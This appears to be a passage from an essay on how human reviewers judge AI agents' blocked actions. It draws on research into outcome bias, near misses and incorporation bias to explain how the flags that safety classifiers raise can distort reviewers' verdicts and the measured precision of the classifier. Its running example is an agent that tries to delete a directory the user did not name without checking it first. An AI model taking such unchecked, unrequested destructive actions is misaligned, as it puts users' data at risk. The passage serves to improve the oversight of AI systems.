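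These are large effects. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random person told of a success would rate the physician's decision higher than a random person told of a failure about 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the average hindsight effect. The original experiment found smaller effects, 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, but its participants saw both versions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The large effect may also be specific to this one case.

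Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the result should count, and the online workers, unlike the Pennsylvania students, generally said it should. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (*d* = 0.64, with a wide interval from 0.21 to 1.08). But most of the workers were doing what they thought right when they judged the decision by its result. They may have understood the question differently from the researchers, or they may have been defending the rating they had already given.

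A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers share its idea of a good decision. If the form asks whether the attempt was reckless, it should state that reviewers must rate the attempt on what the agent could have known. That would deal with misunderstanding but probably not remove all the bias, given the 44 workers and the students who tried to ignore the result and failed.

### Anesthesiologists who judged injuries

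Students and online workers may rely on results because they know little about medicine. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury related to anesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a plausible permanent injury replaced a temporary one, or the reverse.

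The researchers randomly divided the originals and twins into two sets, so that each reviewer judged only one version of a case. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. They used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. Because the ratings moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, oddities in the rewritten cases can't fully explain the effect.

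Some summaries of these figures confuse percentage points with percentages. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), an entry on a US government website about patient safety, reports that care was "approximately 30% more likely" to count as substandard when the outcome was severe. But if 65% of reviewers rate a case appropriate and a worse injury lowers that by 31 points to 34%, the share who do not rate it appropriate rises from 35% to 66%, nearly double.

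Every case in this study involved an injury, so the study compares permanent harm with temporary harm and does not show how the anesthesiologists would have rated care that harmed nobody. The nearest parallel in the deletion example is whether a backup existed. Suppose two reviewers both learn that `exports_old` held live data, but one also learns that there was a good backup and the other that there was none. The agent had not checked for a backup in either case. If the effect carries over, the second reviewer will rate the attempt as more reckless. The parallel is loose, because the anesthesiologists knew of a real injury and these reviewers know only of a loss that could have happened.

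The cases came from a larger project on malpractice claims in anesthesia. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk by Cheney on a companion study in which pairs of reviewers independently judged the same claims. Their agreement about the quality of care was only slight when the injury was temporary and fair to good when it was permanent. The higher agreement could reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended badly. Companies often have two reviewers judge the same case and take their agreement as a sign of reliability. If both know the result, some of that agreement may come from knowing it.

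### Later studies of doctors

Caplan's study had no group of reviewers who were not told the outcome, so it is impossible to tell whether severe injuries lowered the ratings or mild ones raised them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included such a group. They sent written cases to Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and 191 took part. For each of four cases, doctors were randomly assigned to read that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care adequate.

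| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly the whole effect came from the bad outcome. In the chest pain case, hardly any doctors approved of the care to begin with, so a bad outcome could not lower approval much, but a good one raised it from 8% to 24%. With about 60 doctors in each group, the true increase could be considerably smaller or larger. Still, it suggests that a good outcome can make careless treatment look acceptable to a professional.

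In the fourth case, about a headache, the outcome made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen this case as an example of excellent care. They suggest that outcome bias is weaker when care is excellent, and that all the doctors recognised the bad outcome here as rare. The cases came from an earlier American study by Gupta and colleagues, which found the same pattern.

The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 14.9% without an outcome and 32.4% after a bad one. In the chest pain case, it rose from 49.2% to 62.2%, while approval of the care hardly changed. The doctors seem to have shown hindsight bias there, but approval was already so low that outcome bias could lower it only a little. Both biases appeared in the abdominal pain case, and it is unclear how much of the harsher rating came from the higher estimate,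 because Plaum and colleagues did not fix the probabilities as Baron and Hershey had.

About two-thirds of the Dutch doctors had worked for ten years or more, but years of practice made no difference to the ratings. Aiyer and colleagues, however, cite a 2019 study by Liaw and colleagues which suggests that outcome bias weakens with seniority. Few of the Dutch doctors were experienced reviewers, since only one had ever served as an expert for a medical disciplinary committee.

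St Emlyn's *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on a blog for emergency doctors, describes another survey of this kind, in which 93 clinicians were invited to score the care in three cases as if for a hospital's quality review. Each case was randomly given one of two endings, full recovery or death soon after discharge. The post calls the effect hindsight bias, but the clinicians were rating the quality of care, which makes it outcome bias in the sense used here. Studies that use either name may therefore be relevant to a reviewer's verdict, and what the participants rated is a better guide than the title.

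### A survey in which the outcome barely mattered

A survey of doctors in Iowa suggests otherwise. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002), a trade newsletter article, describes how Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested whether polls of ordinary doctors could replace hired expert witnesses. They wrote one-page summaries of malpractice cases in which a doctor had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer a patient. Three covered closed cases, one covered an active case, and three were altered versions of the closed cases. Each summary included key quotations from the medical experts on both sides. The doctors surveyed said whether the patient should have gone to a specialist for further evaluation.

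Changing the patient's symptoms substantially affected the share of doctors who favoured a referral, but changing the outcome barely did. Unbiased reviewers would behave this way, because only the symptoms were available to the doctor at the time.

The newsletter illustrates the finding with a patient who died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, where most of the doctors thought the care adequate, and a young woman who survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis, where 80% thought it inadequate. That comparison proves little, since the two cases differ in much more than their outcomes. The altered versions of the cases provide the relevant evidence, but it is thin. A separate group of doctors answered each of the seven surveys, and 219 family doctors replied in all, or about 31 per version if they were spread evenly. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error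 of up to 25 percentage points. Also, at most two of the three altered versions can have changed only the outcome. The survey makes an effect as large as Caplan's unlikely for these cases, but it could have missed a shift of 10 or 15 points.

If the difference between the studies is real, the questions they asked may explain part of it. Caplan's anesthesiologists judged whether the care as a whole was appropriate. Hartz's doctors judged only whether the patient should have seen a specialist, and could answer by thinking of what they would do with such a patient. A general judgment leaves more room for the feeling that something must have gone wrong.

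The quotations from both sides may also have reduced outcome bias. If a bad result affects ratings partly by drawing attention to the arguments against a decision, it should have less effect when the summary already contains the arguments on both sides. Aiyer and colleagues mention related work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by making the decision maker's intentions more prominent before people gave their ratings.

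The strength of the care also matters, as the Dutch headache case suggests, but it can't explain everything here. In one of Iowa's closed cases, 47% of the family doctors would have made a different decision from the defendant's. Opinion was almost evenly split, so it should have been easy to sway.

A company's form could borrow the more specific question and ask, "Given this directory listing and this request, would you have run the command without checking further?" instead of asking whether the attempt on `exports_old` was reckless. It could then print the best reason for running the command beside the best reason against. The Iowa survey did not test these two changes separately, and nobody appears to have tested either on reviewers of agents' actions.

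### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

Reviewers can defend their use of the outcome on the grounds that they rarely know everything the decision-maker knew. An anesthesiologist sees the patient's colour and breathing, and a written summary contains only some of that. If careless anesthesia leads to permanent injury more often than careful anesthesia, a permanent injury is some evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey accept this argument and apply it to an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses judged a colleague more harshly for leaving a bed rail down when the patient had fallen out of bed. The nurses might reasonably have inferred something about the patient from the fall, such as whether he was alert, that the colleague could have seen at the time.

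The deletion gives a way to work out how much a result can tell. Suppose that half of all attempted deletions come from agents that first checked which programs use the directory, and half from agents that did not. Among those that checked, 5% of the directories still hold live data; among the others, 30% do. A reviewer who can't see whether the agent checked should start at 50%. If the data turn out to be live, the probability that the agent did not check becomes

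$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05} \approx 86\% .$$

If the data are stale, it becomes 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. The reviewer is right to think worse of the agent in the first case and slightly better in the second. The Dutch doctors' ratings of the abdominal pain case had the same lopsided pattern, falling sharply after a bad outcome and hardly rising after a good one, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the doctors were biased.

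The argument has less force against Caplan's study. The researchers had switched half of the injuries themselves, so a switched injury carried no information about the care. But the reviewers did not know this, and may have made a sensible inference that happened to be wrong. The 31-point drop also doesn't have to mean that each reviewer's opinion changed much. If many were close to undecided, a small and justified loss of confidence could have changed their rating from "appropriate" to "less than appropriate". A finer rating scale would help to separate small changes of opinion from large ones.

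This defence doesn't apply to the gambles. A roulette wheel has no hidden history, and the man who lost had the same information as the man who won. The result was not relevant evidence about his choice, but it still influenced participants' ratings. At least part of the effect among doctors is therefore probably bias too, although the gambles can't show how much.

Whether this defence works for reviewers of agents depends on the records they see. An agent's log can contain every command it issued and all the output it received, so a reviewer who reads it can know whether the agent checked the directory. For that reviewer, learning afterwards that the data were live gives no further reason to think the decision was bad. A reviewer who reads only a short summary is closer to the anesthesiologists and has a better excuse for letting the discovery affect the verdict, but reading the log is safer.

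Results can also inform the next decision. If deletions of directories with names like `exports_old` repeatedly turn out to threaten live data, the company has learned that such names are a poor guide to whether a directory is safe to delete, and a later agent that ignores this is more to blame than the first one. Baron and Hershey allow for this learning across a series of similar decisions.

The lack of harm after a block supports neither inference, because the result would have been the same whether or not the agent had checked the directory.

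## Near misses: how the absence of harm affects the judgment

The harmless ending of a blocked deletion and the flag behind the block may pull a reviewer's estimate of the danger in opposite directions. If the facts support a probability of harm $p$, the reviewer reports something like

$$\hat p = p - o + f ,$$

where the harmless ending lowers the estimate by $o$ and the flag raises it by $f$. The company's total comes out too low if $o$ is larger and too high if $f$ is larger.

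Existing research doesn't settle whether the harmless outcome or the flag shifts judgments more. The experiments on outcome bias and those on flags mostly used different tasks and scales, and nobody appears to have measured both shifts on the same stopped actions. The shifts may also not simply add up, because a reviewer who knows that a safeguard stopped the action has an explanation for the harmless ending and may give it little weight. Even if the shifts cancel on average, some kinds of action could look ten points too safe and others ten points too dangerous, and the company would then worry about the wrong ones.

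A company could measure the net effect by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups and giving each group the same stopped actions. One group would learn that the actions were flagged and that they never ran, one would learn only about the flag, one would learn only that the actions never ran, and one would learn neither. The net shift, $f - o$, is the difference between the first group's judgments and the last group's.

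### Luck and intervention

The closest research on how people judge a danger that did no harm is about near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define these as "chance-dependent good outcomes" and exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. A storm that dissipates just before it reaches the coast is a near miss by this definition, while a blocked deletion is closer to the rescues they exclude. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study for the US Department of Defense, defines a near miss more broadly, as an event that could have had serious consequences for people or property but had few or none. This definition does not require luck, so it can include a stopped action.

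A harmless ending justifies different conclusions depending on whether luck played a part in it. Suppose a person knows nothing about deletions of this kind and starts at a 50% chance of harm. If three of them run and do no damage, the urn formula from the section on hindsight bias puts the chance of harm from the next one at 1/5, or 20%. If a safeguard blocks all three, the person has learned nothing about what the deletions would have done and should stay at 50%. It is therefore harder to justify feeling safer after a stopped action than after a storm that did no harm.

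Blocks involve some luck. Anthropic's classifier missed about one dangerous action in six in a small test. A company whose safeguard misses that many should not assume that because it caught one dangerous deletion, it will catch the next.

### Managers who were lucky

In the first study of *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the one who had a near miss, but significantly different ratings to the one who failed. If the managers had decided equally well and differed only in luck, they deserved the same rating, so the difference is another example of outcome bias. Participants also counted the near miss as a success, although the project escaped failure by chance and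 the near miss exposed a weakness in it.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect people's next decisions. In one experiment, everybody read the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that near misses lower the risk people feel without necessarily lowering the probability they would calculate. They suggest that the feeling comes from association and the calculation from following rules. They also concluded that the results could not be explained by participants sensibly revising their estimates in light of the near misses.

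If the same split holds for reviewers of stopped actions, asking them to rate the danger from 0 to 10 would pick up more of the effect than asking for a probability. That would fit the Nixon study, in which people's remembered probabilities barely fell for events they believed had not happened. This is a guess about reviewers, but a company could easily test it by giving one question to half of its reviewers and the other question to the rest.

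Near misses can also distort the judgment of trained people. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports studies by Dillon, Tinsley and others in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. Dolan (2019) describes research on pilots that suggests outcome bias may lead them to take the wrong lessons from close calls.

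### Disasters that did not occur and disasters that almost happened

Tinsley and colleagues found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about whether to evacuate a household before a hurricane, take a cruise in hurricane season, or drill for oil with a storm on the way.

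The three groups in a later hurricane experiment resemble three ways of writing up a blocked action. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told one group about an earlier near miss that had done no damage, told a second about one with obvious signs of damage, and told a third about neither. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. General willingness to take risks was the same in all three groups, but the first group was more optimistic, which accounted for part of the difference in precautions.

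Evidence from outside the core experiments is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of evacuation during two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when the second, Fran, approached.

*Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013), by Rosoff, Cui and John, reports two experiments on how people respond to computer security threats, a setting closer to the work of AI agents. In the first, recalling a near miss made people choose safer responses when the choices were described as gains, whereas Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses reassured people. In the second, which described the choices as losses, people recalled a false alarm, a near miss or an attack that had cost them data. They were most likely to favour the safe response after recalling the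 attack, less likely after the near miss and least likely after the false alarm. A blocked deletion could count as a false alarm or a near miss, depending on what the reviewer believes was in the directory. By these results, a reviewer who treats it as a false alarm will be less careful next time than one who treats it as a near miss.

Safety advisers have used the distinction to give advice about wording. AIHA's *Warning, or False Alarm?*, an article from an association for workplace health professionals, recommends stressing how vulnerable the near miss showed people to be and playing down how well they came through it. The article also suggests why safety professionals read near misses as warnings, though its author admits no study has tested this. The suggested reason is that they assume a fairly constant ratio of near misses to accidents, so more near misses mean that an accident is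 more likely. Someone who instead thinks of each near miss as an accident avoided may find a rising number reassuring. Near misses also reassured risk experts in the 2011 studies, which suggests that professionals as a group are not immune to this effect.

However, the hurricane experiment changed the facts as well as the wording. Some participants read about damage to something nearby, which is a reason to worry about the next storm. The experiment shows that a near miss with visible damage does not reassure people as a harmless one does, but it can't show how much of that difference a company could produce by describing the same facts differently.

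### Auditors who found nothing

The evidence so far concerns how people judge a danger or the person who ran into it. A safeguard's role is more like that of an auditor, who checks a company's accounts and has to investigate when something looks wrong. Accounting researchers call this readiness to investigate professional scepticism. Investigating takes time and often turns up an innocent explanation.

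In a 2016 experiment by Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 96 audit seniors (who supervise junior staff on an audit) rated a staff member who had investigated a suspicious inconsistency. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues repeated it in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) with 89 more experienced seniors from two of the eight largest international accounting firms. In the repeat, a staff member named Sam noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam did extra testing and went over budget. All the seniors learned that the division had moved some operations overseas. Half then learned that the accounts were correct, and the other half learned that the division had been recording revenue too early, a significant misstatement.

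The seniors rated Sam's overall performance from −5 (below expectations) to 5 (above expectations), with 0 for meeting them. Sam averaged 3.26 after finding the misstatement and 1.65 after finding nothing. In the comparable part of the original experiment, the averages were 3.18 and 1.69. The researchers call the lower ratings a penalty, but their average was above 0, so Sam got less credit rather than a bad review. The gap is still large, with a *d* of about 0.97. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random senior who knew of the misstatement would rate Sam higher than a random senior who didn't about 75% of the time.

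Brazel and colleagues also traced how the result affected the rating. When Sam found nothing, seniors saw little benefit in the extra testing and tended to regard the hours as "lost time" instead of a normal cost of the audit. These views were associated with lower ratings.

Remedies have mostly failed. In the original experiment, the effect persisted even when Sam had consulted the senior about the problem, and even when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. In the repeat, some seniors saw a note in the budget file that explained why the inconsistency called for more testing and cited the professional standards. When Sam found nothing, the average was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without. The note may have made seniors slightly more willing to see the overrun as a normal cost, though the evidence is weak. About one in five participants later misremembered whether they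 had seen an explanation, so the test may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that printing a safeguard's rationale beside the block will remove the effect.

Some of the effect may be reasonable. The seniors rated "overall performance", and finding a real misstatement is more useful to an audit firm than finding nothing. A senior might also suppose that Sam had investigated more skilfully when he found a misstatement. But the evidence that led Sam to investigate was identical, so seniors judging only whether he was right to investigate should have given the same answer in both cases.

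Using rewards to offset the effect may cause other problems. Shipman (2021) presents three later experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in which rewarding auditors for justified scepticism that found nothing could make them less sceptical on subsequent tasks with warning signs. The people who set a classifier's threshold might also respond to such rewards.

### Was the action dangerous, and was the block right?

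Sam's case separates two judgments that a reviewer could easily merge. One concerns the action: how likely it was to do harm, and how much. The other concerns the safeguard: whether it was right to stop the action, given what it could detect at the time and what a block costs. Ignoring other costs, a block is worthwhile if

$$p \, s > c ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm on the facts available, $s$ its severity and $c$ the cost of the interruption. With €40,000 at stake in `exports_old`, a block that cost €50 of somebody's time would have been right even at a probability of one in 800, far below the 15% in this case.

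A correct block is therefore poor evidence that the action would have caused harm. Suppose a safeguard stops 100 deletions like this one, and the reviewers correctly agree that it should have stopped them all. About 15 would have destroyed data, so the safeguard prevented about €600,000 of harm. If the company counts every correct block as a prevented loss, it will report €4 million of prevented harm and a precision of 100%. If it instead marks blocks as wrong because the files turned out to be stale, it could conclude that the safeguard is too strict and loosen it.

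Knowing the outcome can also shift judgments of the attempt and the block differently. Because no harm occurred, a reviewer could rate both too favourably. Learning what was in the directory can shift the two ratings in opposite directions. Stale copies make the attempt look milder but the block look like wasted time, while live data make the attempt look more reckless but the block wiser. A form with a single box for "correct block?" would mix these effects, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

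### Three notes on the same deletion

Suppose nobody has yet opened `exports_old`, and the reviewer's file contains the command, the directory listing and the flag. One version of the file adds the note "blocked, no impact", another adds "blocked seconds before data loss", and a third has no note. The predictions in the table are inferred from studies of people judging storms, projects, security threats and audits. Nobody appears to have tested how such notes affect reviewers of agents' actions.

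| File note | Rated danger of the attempt, compared with no note | Rating of the block, compared with no note |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocked, no impact" | Lower | Unclear |
| "Blocked seconds before data loss" | Probably higher | Higher |

The best-supported prediction is that a "no impact" note makes reviewers rate the attempt as less dangerous. The note encourages them to see a disaster that did not occur, and in the hurricane experiment people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read nothing. But that experiment measured what people would do about a future storm, whereas the reviewer rates a past attempt. The note could raise or lower the rating of the block. A reviewer who takes "no impact" to mean that there was nothing to protect would treat the safeguard as Sam was treated after a fruitless investigation. A reviewer who takes it to mean that the safeguard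 worked would give the safeguard credit.

The note "seconds before data loss" describes a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley and colleagues found that such descriptions make people more careful, so the note should produce a higher danger rating than "no impact". The near-miss research is less clear on whether the rating would also be higher than with no note. Another reason the note could raise the rating is that it includes the claim that data would have been lost, which the reviewer is supposed to estimate. That claim should help the safeguard too, as finding the misstatement helped Sam.

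Neither note contains any evidence. Every blocked command had no impact, and if the safeguard checks commands just before they run, every blocked deletion was seconds from running. Nobody has checked the only other claim, "data loss". A note such as "blocked before running; contents of directory not inspected" would be accurate and would not suggest an answer. If somebody later finds live data and no backup, the file should record that finding with the date.

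If a file has a flag but no note, and the reviewer does not think about the aftermath, the flag will probably raise the danger rating with nothing to offset it. Reviewers may see many such files. *Beyond the report*, a study of safety reporting in maternity care, found that clinicians disagreed about whether near misses needed reporting, and that the written reports gave comparatively little space to how staff had recovered from them.

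A company could test the predictions by attaching the notes at random to the same cases. If each reviewer rated one case, the company would need about 17 reviewers per note to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the auditors' at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 100 per note to have the same chance of detecting an effect the size of the average hindsight bias. Because all three files include the flag, the comparison would measure the effect of the notes but not the effect of the flag.

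## What a flag legitimately tells a reviewer

A flag can be evidence about the action, unlike a note such as "blocked, no impact", so a reviewer may be right to raise an estimate because of it. With invented figures, the true number of harmful actions is known, which makes it easier to see how much of the rise is justified.

### What a flag is worth on its own

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, and 200 of them would do harm. The safeguard flags 160 of the harmful actions and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. These figures, and any derived from them below, are illustrative.

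| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Someone who picks one of these actions at random and knows nothing else about it should give it a 2% chance of being harmful, which is the base rate. If they then learn that the safeguard flagged it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability. With $H$ for "would cause harm", $\bar H$ for "would not" and $F$ for "flagged",

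$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F \mid H)\,P(H) + P(F \mid \bar H)\,P(\bar H)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 24.6\% .$$

The probability that a flagged action is harmful is the safeguard's precision, 160 out of 650 in the table. A reviewer is right to raise the estimate from 2% to about 25%, and ignoring the flag would be an error. Raising it to 60% on the assumption that there must have been a good reason for the flag would also be an error, because three in four flagged actions are harmless.

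The same calculation is shorter in odds. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, define the likelihood ratio of a test result as its probability in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in a patient without it. The flag's likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Multiplying the initial odds of harm, 1 to 49, by 16 gives 16 to 49.

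Precision also depends on the base rate. If harmful actions were a tenth as common, the same safeguard would have a precision of about 3%. In a staged test where half of the actions were attacks, it would be 94%. Kohn and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers compared 63 patients who had an abscess near the spine with 126 who did not. Five of the first group and one of the second had all three classic signs, so the researchers reported that 83% of patients with the signs have the disease. That figure holds only where a third of patients have an abscess, as they did in the study because the researchers chose two controls per case. A reviewer who has read that a safeguard was right 94% of the time in testing could, in good faith, make the same mistake by assuming that the figure holds for real actions.

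### A reviewer who has already read the evidence

The reviewer of `exports_old` doesn't start from the base rate. They have read the directory listing and the user's request, and they put the chance of a permanent loss at 15%. Multiplying those odds by 16 would raise the estimate to 74%, but this is correct only if the flag is independent of the facts the reviewer has already used. The safeguard probably judged the deletion on the same listing and request. The ratio the reviewer needs is

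$$\frac{P(F \mid H, E)}{P(F \mid \bar H, E)} ,$$

where $E$ is everything the reviewer has already taken into account.

If the safeguard flags any deletion of a directory the user did not name, it would have flagged `exports_old` whether the data were live or stale, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 15%. If the safeguard also had a record of which programs open which directories, and the reviewer did not, the ratio could be well above 1. A reviewer with the full log usually has at least as much information as Claude Code's classifier.

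Even a flag based on the same facts the reviewer has can be useful, because reviewers overlook things. Like a colleague's second opinion, it gives the reviewer a reason to read the log again. If the reviewer then finds a nightly job that mentions the directory, that fact should raise the estimate, but the flag should not raise it further.

Suppose the reviewer's estimate rises from 15% to 25% after learning of the flag, which nearly doubles the odds. If the safeguard had independent information that justified multiplying the odds by 16, the reviewer has underreacted. If it only applied the fixed rule, the estimate should not have risen at all. We therefore can't tell from the size of a shift whether it was biased unless we also know what information the safeguard had.

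### When the reviews are supposed to measure the safeguard

A reviewer who wants to use the flag properly needs to know how often flags are right. That figure is the safeguard's precision, which the company hopes to learn from the reviews. If the company tells its reviewers that 40% of flags are right, reviewers who can't tell from the logs which of the 650 deletions and uploads were dangerous might write 40% on every form. The company would then average the forms and report a precision of 40%, even if every flag had been false.

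In a less extreme and more likely case, the reviewers recognise all 160 harmful actions, but the flag also leads them to call 98 of the 490 harmless ones harmful. The measured precision is then 258 out of 650, or 39.7%, when the true figure is 24.6%, and the number of prevented harms is overstated by 61%. If each harm would have cost €10,000, the company would report €2.58 million in prevented losses when the safeguard had prevented €1.6 million.

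The safeguard would look better on other measures too. If the reviewers also judged all 9,350 unflagged actions correctly, they would count 298 harmful actions, 258 of them flagged. The safeguard's recall would appear to be 87% instead of 80%, and its false positive rate 4% instead of 5%.

The 98 errors alone don't prove that the flag caused them. A harmless command can look alarming even to a reviewer who doesn't know it was flagged, and the count includes those mistakes too. Companies can correct for these mistakes by using cases whose danger they already know, which a later section covers.

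Researchers who use language models to label text have measured this kind of circularity. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled the topics in transcripts with or without a model's suggestions. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time on average without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. Scored against the labels experts made with its help, the model had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 79.5%, both significantly higher than against the unaided labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Scoring the model against labels made with its suggestions raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

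Some of the extra agreement may be reasonable, since the suggestions could have pointed the experts to topics they had missed. The labels would then be better, but they still wouldn't be a fair test of the model, because a rival model whose suggestions the experts never saw wouldn't have the same advantage. Both studies concern subjective labelling, and judging what a blocked command would have done is often subjective too.

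### Incorporation bias in studies of medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the procedure used to decide which patients have the disease. If the test is part of that standard, the comparison has incorporation bias. When a reviewer judges a stopped action, the safeguard is the test and the reviewer's verdict is the reference standard, so a reviewer who counts the flag as evidence makes the test part of the standard.

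The warning goes back at least to *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They identified two causes for many tests proving worthless after an optimistic introduction. One was that researchers had not interpreted the test and established the diagnosis independently of each other. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, gives the example of prostate-specific antigen, a blood substance used to test for prostate cancer. In some studies of the test's accuracy, the antigen level was among the criteria for deciding who had cancer.

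Kohn and colleagues describe a case closer to the review of stopped actions. In a study evaluating a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. They could not see the blood test results, but they could see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size. In the same way, a high measured precision could show only how much weight reviewers give to flags.

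Sources define incorporation bias differently. Kohn and colleagues use the term when researchers fail to hide the test result from expert reviewers. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, call that test-review bias and reserve "incorporation bias" for the extreme form, in which the result is a formal component of the reference standard. By their usage, a reviewer who merely knows about the flag is at risk of test-review bias, while a review form that tells reviewers to count the flag as one sign of danger would produce incorporation bias.

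In a draft chapter for the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, Reitsma and colleagues advise anyone assessing an accuracy study to ask whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the test result. That knowledge is more likely to bias a subjective standard, such as an expert's opinion, than an automated measurement. They note that when a panel of experts makes the diagnosis, researchers may decide to withhold the result from the panel. By that reasoning, a flag is much more likely to bias a reviewer who guesses from the directory name `exports_old` than one who opens the directory and finds the billing program's files.

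The draft recommends QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging the quality of accuracy studies, but the University of Bristol now recommends its successor, QUADAS-3, which appeared in February 2026. QUADAS-3 assesses each estimate in a study separately instead of the study as a whole. That would suit safeguards, because a developer can have a sound estimate of recall based on staged attacks and a doubtful estimate of precision based on reviewers who knew about the flags.

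A flawed study can still be usable if the likely direction of its bias is known. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had undoubtedly used the scans. This bias could only have made the scans look better, so the finding that they performed poorly stood. A company could reason in the same way if reviewers who knew about the flags found a precision of only 5%. But it would have to be sure that knowing nothing bad had happened hadn't lowered the reviewers' estimates by more than the flags raised them.

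### Is following a flag a form of anchoring?

Anchoring happens when people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who had seen 65 guessed 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the answer, so its effect on their guesses was an error.

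Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to using this label for people who follow a machine's advice. He examines a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples consistent with that claim. In the main part of the first experiment, the AI was 58% accurate because the experimenters had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. In a second experiment, workers without the AI did better than workers with it on cases where the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as evidence of harmful anchoring. Collins replies that workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring all the advice, and that those who had it did better on cases where it was right. He proposes treating the advice as a prior, a starting belief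 that people revise as they see more evidence. Before calling someone biased, one would need a model of what a sensible person would do with the same information.

Suppose a worker thinks, from the student's record, that there is a 70% chance the AI's prediction is wrong. If the AI were right 85% of the time, as the experimenters falsely claimed, and its errors were independent of the worker's, the worker should put the chance that it is right at 71% and follow it. At its true accuracy of 58%, the worker should put that chance at 37% and overrule it. Workers who followed the advice gave it more weight than its accuracy deserved, but the experimenters caused the mistake by overstating that accuracy.

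Collins goes further and argues that people usually follow algorithms too little. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which humans and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. His claim may well be true of statistical predictions, but it is less clear for judgments about one company's server, where a reviewer can often open the directory and the safeguard cannot.

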